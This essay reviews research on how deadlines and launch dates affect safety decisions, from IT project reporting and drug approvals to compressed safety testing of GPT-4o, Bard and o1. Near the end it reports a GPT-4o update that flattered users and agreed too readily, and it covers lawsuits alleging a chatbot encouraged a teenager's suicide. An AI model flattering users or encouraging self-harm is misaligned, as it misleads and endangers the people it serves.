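Most people care about doing the right thing as well as about their careers, so they may behave better than this calculation implies. Researchers who study software projects usually divide the decision into three steps. People decide whether the bad news ought to be reported, then whether reporting it is their own responsibility, and then whether they are willing to do it. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) describes an early experiment on this decision, which varied how much damage would follow if the project failed.

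Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, tested whether people's willingness to report problems depends on who is at fault and how soon the product is due. The details here come from an earlier version of the study, *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007). The researchers recruited 192 undergraduates and kept 159 after excluding those who failed a check or didn't finish the questionnaire. Each student imagined working on a software project and discovering major defects in one of its two main parts. Some were told that an outside supplier had written the faulty part and had agreed to take the blame for any delay, while others were told that the faulty part was their own responsibility. The customer expected delivery in either one month or 12 months. All the students were told that they could lose their job if they were found responsible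 for a delay.

As one might expect, students were more willing to tell their boss when the supplier was at fault. The effect of the deadline is more surprising, because urgency made students slightly more willing to report the defects. Students who felt more urgency were more likely to think that the boss ought to know, and that telling the boss was their own duty. Urgency had no significant effect on willingness apart from this. Multiplying the estimated effects along each route and adding them gives the total:

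effect of urgency = (0.22 × 0.61 × 0.49) + (0.12 × 0.49) ≈ 0.12

A student who felt one standard deviation more urgency was about 0.12 standard deviations more willing to report, a small effect. For fault, the figure was about 0.26.

Park and colleagues suggest that managers could encourage reporting by stressing how little time remains to fix defects. Their study is some evidence against the idea that deadlines silence people, but it may not apply to the last days before a launch. Students with a month left could still hope to save the delivery date by reporting the defects quickly, whereas reporting a serious fault the night before a launch usually means giving up the date. The comparison was also fairly weak, since even students with 12 months left rated the urgency at about 5.1 out of 7, against 6.4 for those with one month. The students were also only saying what they would do, with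 no real boss to face.

Another experiment in Park's dissertation more closely resembles a launch. Some participants imagined that new software for cancer radiation machines would go to thousands of hospitals the following week, and that they had just found a bug that could kill patients. In the story, their boss had fired people for reporting bugs, and nobody would ever know if they kept quiet. The bug endangered 99% of patients in one version and one in a billion in another. Other participants read a similar story about investment software that could bankrupt its users.

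Participants' willingness to report the bug correlated more strongly with how much harm they thought it would do (0.57) than with their scores on a questionnaire about personal morality (0.24). This suggests that people are likely to report obvious dangers, but real testers seldom know whether a bug threatens nearly everyone or almost no one. At Thiokol, Boisjoly was worried about the O-rings but could not quantify the danger.

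### Ethics staff at technology companies

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on making AI products fairer or less harmful at large technology or consulting companies. Colleagues were seldom openly hostile to these ethics staff and said they wanted to help, but product managers controlled the time and money, and senior managers had already set launch dates. One former employee said teams liked her suggestions but then told her "we have to get to launch". Another said no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

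Teams also tended to ask for an ethics review late, after training a model but before releasing it. By then any large change threatened the launch date, so the reviewer became the person causing the delay. Interviewees who had seen products at the design stage found it much easier to get changes made.

The burden of proof was often on the people with doubts, as it had been on Thiokol's engineers. An intern at a company that made money from users' attention had to find evidence that its product was causing real-world harm. The evidence had to show convincingly that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by restricting it. The intern never saw evidence that strong, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it.

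Speaking up could also be risky. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to become the whistle-blower if a problem appeared close to a launch, and he had no protection. He thought it was unreasonable to expect fairly junior people to tell a team to cancel its product.

These interviews are good evidence of how launch dates discourage objections, but they can't show how often this happens. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but these restrictions may have kept out those with the most to report. The interviewees mostly dealt with fairness and discrimination, where people disagree about what counts as a fault. Engineers may find it easier to stop a launch over something that is clearly broken.

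A few interviewees worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of every project and sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. Most of these interviewees supported the system. When an assessment is required, nobody has to volunteer to raise the subject.

### What a successful launch teaches

After a launch succeeds, people celebrate and tend to forget how close it came to failing. A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not, and people should treat it as a warning.

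Suppose a team doesn't know whether its rocket has a sound design, which fails on 1% of launches, or a dangerous one, which fails on 10%. It considers the two equally likely. The sound design also produces a near miss on 3% of launches, and the dangerous one on 30%. After a near miss, the chance that the design is dangerous is 30 ÷ (30 + 3), or about 91%. The table gives the chance that the next launch will fail, depending on what the team learns from this one:

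| What the team learns | Chance that the next launch fails |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5.5% |
| The launch failed | 9.2% |
| The launch succeeded after a near miss | 9.2% |
| The launch succeeded with no sign of trouble | 4.5% |
| The launch succeeded, but nobody looked for near misses | 5.3% |

With these numbers, a near miss should worry the team exactly as much as a failure. But a team that records only whether the rocket reached orbit will become slightly more confident after a near miss.

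*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people judge managers by the outcome of their decisions, even when the outcome depends on luck. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated the manager of an uncrewed space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and the manager whose mission failed much lower. NASA staff showed the same bias, even though the story was about their own kind of work.

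In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options. They felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. Better statistics may therefore not be enough, since a team can know the odds and still feel reassured by a lucky escape. At NASA, repeated reassurance of this kind was part of the normalization of deviance that preceded both shuttle accidents.

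Pilots make similar judgements. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 142 pilots read about fictional pilots who flew into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The participants judged close calls much as they judged flights that had gone smoothly.

Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. A launch party encourages the first view because everyone is there to celebrate a success.

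Airlines show that organisations can learn from near misses. *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) describes a study by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of data from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines learned from near misses when the event belonged to a category already known to cause accidents, but were less likely to learn from unfamiliar events or those they considered harmless. This is a serious limitation for new technologies, whose makers have had little time to find out which small faults lead to accidents.

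In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Vinit Desai compared how past successes and past failures affected the later performance of organisations that launch rockets into orbit. The organisations learned more from failures than from successes. They also retained what they learned from failures longer, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

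Complacency doesn't explain all of this. In the example above, a failure raises the estimated risk by 3.7 percentage points, while a success that nobody examines lowers it by only 0.2, so even a perfectly careful team would learn more from a single failure. A failure also leads to an inquiry, money for repairs and usually a pause in flying, and the effects of these are hard to separate from the effect of the lesson itself. But organisations can investigate successes too. Camera images and inspections revealed foam loss and O-ring damage on shuttle flights that had returned safely.

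### Rewards for shipping

Rewards can turn a tendency to overlook near misses into a habit. Ali and colleagues report that employees' promotions depended on meeting launch deadlines and improving the company's chosen measures, such as revenue or monthly users. Checking for harms could delay the launch, and its results were hard to count.

Someone who prevents harm has a hard time proving it. Suppose a careful tester delays ten launches, each of which had an independent 2% chance of causing serious harm. There is about an 82% chance that all ten would have gone ahead without serious harm (0.98^10). Each delay was still the right decision if its drawbacks were smaller than the benefit of avoiding that 2% risk, but colleagues will probably remember ten false alarms. If one delay did prevent a disaster, nobody can tell which one. A manager who launched on time has a product to point to, and may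 have moved to another job before any harm appears.

People can find a launch rewarding without any bonus or promotion. Calvin French-Owen, an experienced engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, helped to build Codex, an AI agent that writes software. Gizmodo's *An Engineer's Diary Reveals the Human Cost* quotes his blog post about the seven-week sprint from the first line of code to the public launch in May 2025. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and on most weekends, while caring for a newborn. On the last night, five people stayed until 4 am to install the software, then returned for an 8 am announcement and livestream. He called the launch one of the highlights of his career.

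*A former OpenAI engineer describes what it's really like to work there* lists the rest of the small team as around eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people to bring the product to market and a product manager. Users arrived as soon as Codex appeared in ChatGPT's sidebar, and within 53 days it had generated more than 630,000 public pull requests, or proposed code changes. A team gets that kind of reward within hours of launching, but there is no equivalent figure for harm avoided.

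Nothing in French-Owen's account suggests that anyone hid a fault in Codex. But it is easy to imagine that someone with a doubt at 4 am would have been reluctant to disappoint exhausted colleagues four hours before a public event. Tiredness could also have kept people from noticing a fault at all.

French-Owen defended OpenAI's culture. According to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, he praised its "strong bias to action", which let small groups start projects without asking permission. In principle, people with that freedom may also feel free to raise a problem. French-Owen thought it was a misconception that OpenAI neglected safety. He saw many people working on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and fewer working on more theoretical risks, such as an AI system seeking power.

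Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who left OpenAI in the month French-Owen joined, was much more critical. Fortune (2024) quotes his complaint that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and reports that around half of the company's safety-focused staff left within a few months in 2024. The two accounts partly concern different things, since Leike was describing the years before French-Owen arrived and worked on the long-term risks that French-Owen agreed were not the main focus. Neither was a neutral observer, because French-Owen's product team had just had a great success and Leike had resigned in protest.

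### Whether celebration helps people speak up

Celebrations could also make people more willing to speak up. People who trust each other may find it easier to admit mistakes, and a party is one way to build trust. A team that has already succeeded might feel secure enough to postpone its next launch.

There is good evidence that people speak up more when they trust that they won't be punished for it. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, found that better-led hospital nursing teams reported more medication errors, apparently because their members were more willing to discuss them. She later studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that teams were better at asking for feedback and discussing errors when they had more psychological safety, the shared belief that nobody will be punished or humiliated for speaking up. Once she had accounted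 for this, a team's confidence that it could do its job made no further difference.

This suggests that celebration helps people speak up only if it makes them less afraid of the consequences. A party that makes a team proud of its record might not encourage dissent, and could discourage it if objecting comes to seem disloyal. Nobody seems to have tested launch parties directly, but how managers react to bad news clearly matters. In a third experiment in his dissertation, Park found that participants were less willing to report a problem when they imagined managers who responded badly to criticism. They were also less willing when decisions were centralised and there was no formal way to send criticism upwards.

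What leaders praise probably matters too. Design World describes a study of problems recorded on NASA's uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010. People recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and also when leaders emphasised the project's importance. The second result supports publicity and ceremony, which show people that their work matters. A speech about a mission's importance might therefore make engineers more alert, while one about meeting the launch date might not.

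Even a team that isn't afraid to speak up needs someone who will act on its concerns. HealthCare.gov opened on its planned date despite two years of documented warnings.

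## Measured harm from decisions made close to a deadline

Records of drug approvals, unlike accident inquiries, include the hurried decisions that turned out well. Regulators publish the date of every approval, so researchers can use the dates alone to identify approvals that were probably rushed. Regulators also collect reports of side effects for years after each approval.

A company usually spends five to ten years testing a drug on people before it applies to sell it. The regulator's staff then read an application that can run to 100,000 pages. They decide whether to approve the drug and, if so, at what dose, for which patients and with what warnings. A hurried reviewer might approve a drug that is too dangerous, or approve a useful drug without warning that it reacts badly with another.

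### Approvals at the end of the year

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied 3,312 drugs approved in the United States since 1980 and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15.07% of approvals in the United States and 21.06% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Regulators also approved about 50% more drugs in the last third of a month than in either of the other thirds, although the last third is only slightly longer.

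Cohen and colleagues think this pattern arises because reviewers like to finish pending work before a new month or year begins. Official targets do not explain it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to finish an ordinary review within 300 days and the European Medicines Agency within 210, but both count from the day each application arrives, so the due dates fall throughout the year. The FDA reports its output for a budget year that ends in September, so staff trying to reach an annual total would hurry in that month.

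Reviewers could also clear pending applications by rejecting them, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that approval is more tempting because agencies advertise how many drugs they approve, companies and patients protest rejections, and nobody sees the harm a rejected drug would have done. They had no dates for rejections, so they could not check whether rejections also surge in December.

Holidays have a similar effect, but only where people celebrate them. The FDA approves more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving than in an ordinary week, while regulators in other countries approve slightly fewer. In the week before Lunar New Year, approvals rise in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or Europe. The surges are therefore unlikely to come from something that affects every country at once, such as the season in which companies finish their trials.

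To measure harm, Cohen and colleagues counted the side effects that doctors, patients and manufacturers had reported for each drug in the United States and the European Union. They compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, using a model of this form:

log(1 + reports) = a × (1 if approved in December, otherwise 0) + adjustments for disease and year

The percentage difference in reports is then roughly e^a − 1. For American drugs a was 0.207, which means about 23% more reports for those approved in December. The same conversion gives the other figures:

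| When the regulator approved the drug | Reports in the US | Reports in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| December | 23% more | 18% more |
| Last ten days or so of a month | 24% more | 8% more |
| Week before Thanksgiving | 144% more | 27% fewer |

The American December figure and the European figures for month-ends and Thanksgiving fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The American Thanksgiving figure is clearly significant but suspiciously large, since hurrying before a long weekend is unlikely to be six times as harmful as hurrying before the end of the year. Regulators approve few drugs in any one week, so a handful of drugs with very many reports could produce a difference that large.

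### Whether haste caused the extra reports

A safe drug can attract more reports of harm than a dangerous one if far more people take it. If December's drugs were more popular, they would look more harmful than they are. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the number of prescriptions of the American drugs, and the December difference remained, with about 24% more reports of deaths.

Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others in their chemistry or biological target, and they had not spent unusually long under review. This suggests that regulators were not saving their hardest cases for the end of the year.

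Companies might time their applications so that their riskiest drugs come up for decision during the rush. To check this, Cohen and colleagues calculated when each American drug's decision was due, which is ten months after an ordinary application or six months after an urgent one. Drugs due in December had no more reports than other drugs, which suggests the problem lies in when the FDA decided rather than when the company applied. But the margin of error runs from about 41% fewer reports to 31% more, so the result doesn't rule out a 20% increase.

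The size of the rush also seems to matter. In years when December's share of approvals was nine percentage points higher, each American drug approved that month had about 10% more reports. This is consistent with reviewers reading less carefully when they have more to finish.

One check went less well than the paper suggests. FDA staff have no reason to hurry before Lunar New Year, so drugs approved in the US that week should not have more reports of harm than others. Their total number of reports was not significantly higher, but the paper's appendix shows about 67% more reports of deaths and 66% more reports of serious harm, both statistically significant. The method can evidently produce a "holiday effect" when nobody was rushing for a holiday, so the Thanksgiving result deserves less weight. The December and month-end results rest on many more drugs, so a few unusual drugs are less likely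 to explain them.

### The estimate of 1,400 deaths a year

Cohen and colleagues made a rough estimate of what December's haste costs in the United States and the European Union. They started from 77 drugs approved each December and an average of 1,200 reports for each drug approved at other times:

extra reports = 77 × 1,200 × 20% ≈ 18,500

extra deaths = 18,500 × 7.6% ≈ 1,400

The 7.6% is the share of American reports that involve a death. At $885,000 per life, a low figure taken from government compensation payments, the loss is about $1.2 billion a year. Other assumptions raise the estimate to 9,000 deaths and $8 billion.

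The source of the 77 is unclear. The percentages above imply about 500 American and 1,030 foreign approvals in all the Decembers covered, or about 44 a year even with Asia included. With 44 drugs, the same calculation gives about 800 deaths. The 77 may count a drug once for every European country that approved it.

The other inputs are also uncertain. Reports record only suspected harm, and some of the patients might have died anyway, but doctors and patients also fail to report many side effects. The calculation assumes that regulators would still have approved all these drugs at a calmer time of year, but with better doses and warnings. If some should never have reached patients, haste did more harm than calculated.

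Cohen and colleagues also could not count the patients who benefited from a quick approval. If regulators are generally too cautious, a laxer review in December could do more good than harm. But that would be a reason to relax the standard all year, since a drug's safety doesn't depend on when it is reviewed.

### Approvals just before an official deadline

The older research on drug approvals is about formal deadlines, and its findings are much more disputed. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The agency had to decide on most new drugs within 12 months, or within six months for the most urgently needed. In 1997 the 12-month deadline became ten months. Congress has to renew the fees every few years, and by 2008 they paid for about half of the FDA's spending on new drug reviews, so many reviewers could have lost their jobs if the agency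 missed its deadlines.

The deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After the law took effect, an urgent drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as one in its fourth month. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the law. When the ordinary deadline moved from 12 months to ten, a peak appeared at ten months.

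Whether the drugs approved at those peaks were more dangerous is disputed. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published the first comparison in 2008 with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if its maker later withdrew it for safety reasons or the FDA added a black-box warning, the most prominent kind on a label. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14 of the 21 drugs with such problems had won approval in the two months before their deadline.

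The FDA objected that its records gave different approval times. Its director of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. In July 2008 Carpenter published corrected figures, the raw data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* quotes him admitting that the team had "omitted four or five of the black box warnings" and complaining that the FDA had missed many too.

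| | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 14% of 97 drugs | 3% of 216 drugs |
| Corrected figures | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrections cut the ratio from more than four to about three. Chance alone would rarely produce the remaining gap, but it rests on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Moving five of those 13 to the other group would narrow the gap to 9.6% versus 6.9%, so a dispute over approval dates could decide the result.

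The 2012 study covered 337 drugs over a slightly longer period and adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty, its urgency and the company's experience. Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Because withdrawals are rare, the margin of error for the second figure runs from about 1.5 to 32.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the last steps of a review, when staff settle the wording of the label and may ask a committee of outside experts for advice. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that deadlines made them rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were significantly less likely to go before a committee than drugs reviewed without deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline seemed even less likely to,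 but only one of two analyses supported that result.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the 2012 findings. They argued that Carpenter and colleagues had left out obvious differences between the drugs and made several clear errors in the data. After correcting for both, they found the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Both sides were defending positions they already held, since Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study.

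Andreas Schick and Nardinelli returned to the subject in 2017 with other FDA officials, in a study of more than 200 drugs. According to RAPS, an association of people who work in drug regulation, they found that closeness to the deadline did not predict later withdrawals or black-box warnings. Only 11 drugs were withdrawn and 30 received such warnings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that reviewers might not have been able to foresee these problems. If so, more time would not have helped them.

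Nicholas Downing and colleagues, a team from outside the FDA, reached a different answer that year. They studied 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, and also counted the FDA's less drastic safety announcements. Safety events were nearly twice as frequent for drugs approved near the deadline, but less frequent for drugs reviewed in under 200 days. According to Fricker, who reported on the study for a cancer news site, 60% of the psychiatric drugs had a safety event, compared with 21.4% of those for cancer and blood diseases. Because these rates differ so much, a slightly uneven mix of diseases between the groups being compared could create or hide a deadline effect. Downing's team called for more research on approvals near deadlines.

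The low rate among quick reviews suggests an explanation that doesn't involve carelessness. Reviewers may finish the easy drugs early and still be working on the hard ones when the deadline arrives. The drugs approved last would then be the most troublesome, even if every review were equally thorough. Adjusting for novelty and urgency removes some of this difference, but no dataset records a reviewer's private doubts about a drug.

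If deadlines caused harm, drugs as a whole should have become somewhat more dangerous after 1992. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of black-box warnings. This is weak evidence against Carpenter's findings, because only about 28% of drugs in the corrected data won approval near a deadline. Even if haste caused the whole ten-point gap, the overall rate of problems would rise by less than three points, and researchers would need well over a thousand drugs in each period to detect that rise reliably. The fees also paid for more reviewers, which may have improved the other reviews.

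The dispute remains unsettled. Both sides start from data showing that approvals bunch before deadlines, but their disagreement depends on a few dozen drugs. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* follows a larger group of drugs, approved between 2001 and 2019, up to the end of 2024. It compares them by factors such as disease and type of approval, but not by how close to the deadline they were approved.

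### Computer projects bought in the last week of the budget year

US federal agencies generally lose any money they have not spent by September 30. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that agencies spend 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the budget year as in an average week during the rest of the year. That week accounts for almost 9% of the year's contract spending (4.9 ÷ (51 + 4.9)), compared with about 2% if spending were even.

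Liebman and Mahoney used government quality ratings for $130 billion of information technology projects to test whether the rush led to worse purchases. According to an earlier version of the paper, projects bought in the last week of the fiscal year were between 2.2 and 5.6 times as likely to rate below the middle of the scale. One agency could carry unspent technology money into the next year, and its technology spending showed no last-week surge or drop in quality.

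That exception is useful because it shows what happens when the date remains but no longer matters. But it covers only one agency, which may have been better run in other ways. Hurried checking may also be only part of the problem. Officials with money about to expire have a reason to buy things they otherwise wouldn't, and checking those purchases more carefully would not make pointless ones worthwhile.

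### How far the findings apply to product launches

None of these reviewers and buyers was preparing a public event or racing a competitor, so the studies come fairly close to testing the effect of deadlines alone. Holidays could also affect decisions through people's mood, but approvals surge at the end of March too, when few people feel festive. A date can evidently change decisions even when nobody has announced it and missing it carries no penalty.

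A company that postpones a launch usually loses more than an FDA reviewer who leaves a drug until January. The company may lose sales and embarrass its leaders, while the reviewer only carries unfinished work into the new year. But the company also suffers from a bad launch, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, whereas a reviewer may have changed jobs before a drug's side effects become known. It is therefore unclear which of them a deadline would sway more.

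Another difference is that the approval studies concern how people use results they already have, because drug companies finish their trials before the regulator's review period starts. The studies therefore provide little evidence about cutting tests short, which is what happened at HealthCare.gov and TSB. The equivalent at a product launch is the time between the last test report and the go/no-go decision, when reviewers read the findings and decide on warnings and limits.

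Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects, but that doesn't mean a rushed technology launch would cause 20% more harm. Doctors take up a new drug gradually, and its rarer side effects can take years to show. Software can reach every user on the first day, but its makers may notice a fault within hours and withdraw it. Estimating the effect for launches would require records like those of the drug regulators, and most companies have no duty to keep them.

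## How launch dates have affected safety testing at AI labs

Most evidence about launch dates at AI companies comes from journalists, lawsuits and the companies themselves, because there are no records like those that drug regulators keep. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT on May 13, 2024.

### GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first major chance to use its new safety framework. A "preparedness" team ran the tests for catastrophic risks and sent a scorecard to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the Washington Post report in the Sun Journal describes how the team tried to fit its tests in before then.

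In April a representative of the team realised that the time for testing would be tight. He and the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start work as soon as the final model arrived. These preparations, including booking human evaluators, cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results of the tests, which began after OpenAI had sent out the party invitations.

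The team then ran its tests in a single week, and employees complained. Three people told the Post anonymously that some team members felt pressured to hurry. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

The team's representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that nobody wanted to repeat it. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had tested the model extensively, internally and with outsiders. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for more safety work and would allow more time in future. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* adds that continuing safety tests delayed the voice feature until the autumn. OpenAI was therefore willing to postpone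 part of the product, though it kept the launch date for the rest.

A later Fortune investigation, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), is less favourable to the company. It reports that the teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the date. They pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier models at the safety teams' request, but this time she said the date could not move. According to Fortune's sources, the team had not finished or verified all its tests by the launch, although its preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe. The two accounts conflict on whether the tests were complete, which matters much more than whether the teams had seven days or nine.

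The fallback version was a sensible precaution because it let OpenAI respond to a bad result by changing what it released, without changing the date. But it could only help if the result arrived before the launch. One of Fortune's sources said that after people had started using GPT-4o, a safety researcher found that it seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's views or get them to do something.

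OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical. Under its rules, OpenAI could deploy only models rated medium or below, so a high persuasion score could have blocked the launch. The card, published on August 8, almost three months after the launch, rated persuasion as borderline medium and the other three risks as low. OpenAI told Fortune that higher scores in later tests came from a flaw in those tests, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely.

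Outsiders can't tell who is right about the score. Even if OpenAI is right, its staff needed time after the launch to discover that the alarming result was a mistake. An evaluation window should therefore include time to resolve disputed results as well as to run the tests. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion as a condition of release when it revised its framework in April 2025, so the question of persuasion no longer arises in the same way.

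OpenAI seems to have chosen the date for competitive reasons. Kahn and colleagues report that it scheduled its live webcast for May 13 to draw attention away from Google's annual developer conference, Google I/O, which was due to open the next day. OpenAI denies this and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. The date left the testers short of time, whatever the reason for it.

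The party is much weaker evidence. OpenAI had a fallback version ready, so it could have launched that in May, and celebrated, even if the new version had failed. The invitations suggest that leaders were confident of a launch, but many of the employees who complained were confident too.

### Lawsuits over the GPT-4o launch date

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises their complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT made their son dependent on it and encouraged his suicide. The complaint also alleges that Altman sped up the GPT-4o launch to beat Google and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The family's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would put the alleged rush to market on trial.

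The suit claims that OpenAI first planned the release for late 2024, according to *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege* in Daily Citizen, which is published by the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family. The suit also alleges that moving the date cut months of planned safety testing to seven days, PPC Land reports. If true, this would show a date overriding a test plan much more clearly than anything in the press reports. Fortune's sources support the part about Google but do not mention an earlier plan to launch late in the year.

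OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* describes a court filing in which the company argues that Raine broke the terms of use and worked around the safety filters, and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. OpenAI (2025) also said the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

Even if the family proves that Altman moved the date, it would still have to show that the move contributed to the harm. The tests that OpenAI compressed into a week were for catastrophic risks, and more of them would probably not have revealed how the model treated a distressed teenager. The family argues in its complaint that OpenAI checked the model's safety almost entirely with single prompts, although the danger lay in long conversations. Extra time would have helped only if testers had used it to examine those conversations.

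TIME (2025) reported that the family amended its complaint in October 2025 to also allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on conversations about self-harm after the launch, in the months before the death. According to the family's lawyers, this changed the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

Raine's case is among the ChatGPT cases that the court coordinated in February 2026, according to Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, repeats the allegation about the single week of testing and quotes the remark about the party. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), Swift reported that lawyers told the judge in July that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation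 to last for years. The judge was still organising the plaintiffs' legal team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits. These suits accuse OpenAI of moving from one release to the next with too little safety testing, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The accusations remain unproven. If the cases reach trial, OpenAI's planning records could show when it set the May date and what it had planned before.

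### Other releases under pressure

Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a rival chatbot in its Bing search engine, and promised to open Bard to the public within weeks. In March, two reviewers on Google's responsible-innovation team recommended blocking the release because they thought Bard was not ready. Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in the New York Times that April that the team's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from the safety review and played down the risks, according to two people familiar with the process. Bard opened to its first users on March 21.

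Gennai replied that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and had added risks to the document. She also said that reviewers were not supposed to recommend for or against releasing Bard, because it was an experiment. Google said it had limited the release because of such concerns. Limiting the release was a safeguard, but calling Bard an experiment took away the reviewers' power to object. If the two people's account is right, the reviewers were overridden. Competition is the most likely reason, since Google had been trying to catch up with ChatGPT for months. The public promise in February also made a long delay more embarrassing.

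OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, in September 2024, while it was raising money from investors. Kahn and colleagues report that many staff thought the model was unready, and some thought it was not safe enough. OpenAI released it despite their objections. According to one source, Altman wanted to show investors that the company was still ahead. The team that refines a model's answers normally finishes before a release, but it was still working on o1 weeks afterwards. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said that the release had demonstrated rigorous testing.

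The full version of o1 followed on December 5, the first day of "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of daily livestreams, each presenting a new product or feature. OpenAI's report on the model shows that the company's catastrophic-risk tests and the outside testers' work used a "near-final" version. The company then trained the model further to follow instructions and formatting requests better. It reran some other safety tests on the released version, but judged that the earlier catastrophic-risk results still applied.

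The judgement that the change was harmless may well have been right, since small formatting changes are unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of biology. But nobody can be sure without a test, and the people who made that judgement worked for the company that had promised a launch. A daily series makes a deadline more public, because a missing episode would be obvious. OpenAI could have reordered the episodes, though, and no public record shows that staff skipped the final tests because of the date. Any company that keeps improving a model until the day it ships could also release a version that hasn't had its final tests.

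In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began to withdraw it on April 28, three days after completing the release. OpenAI wrote on May 2 that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the update. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and so no figures to support their concern. It decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

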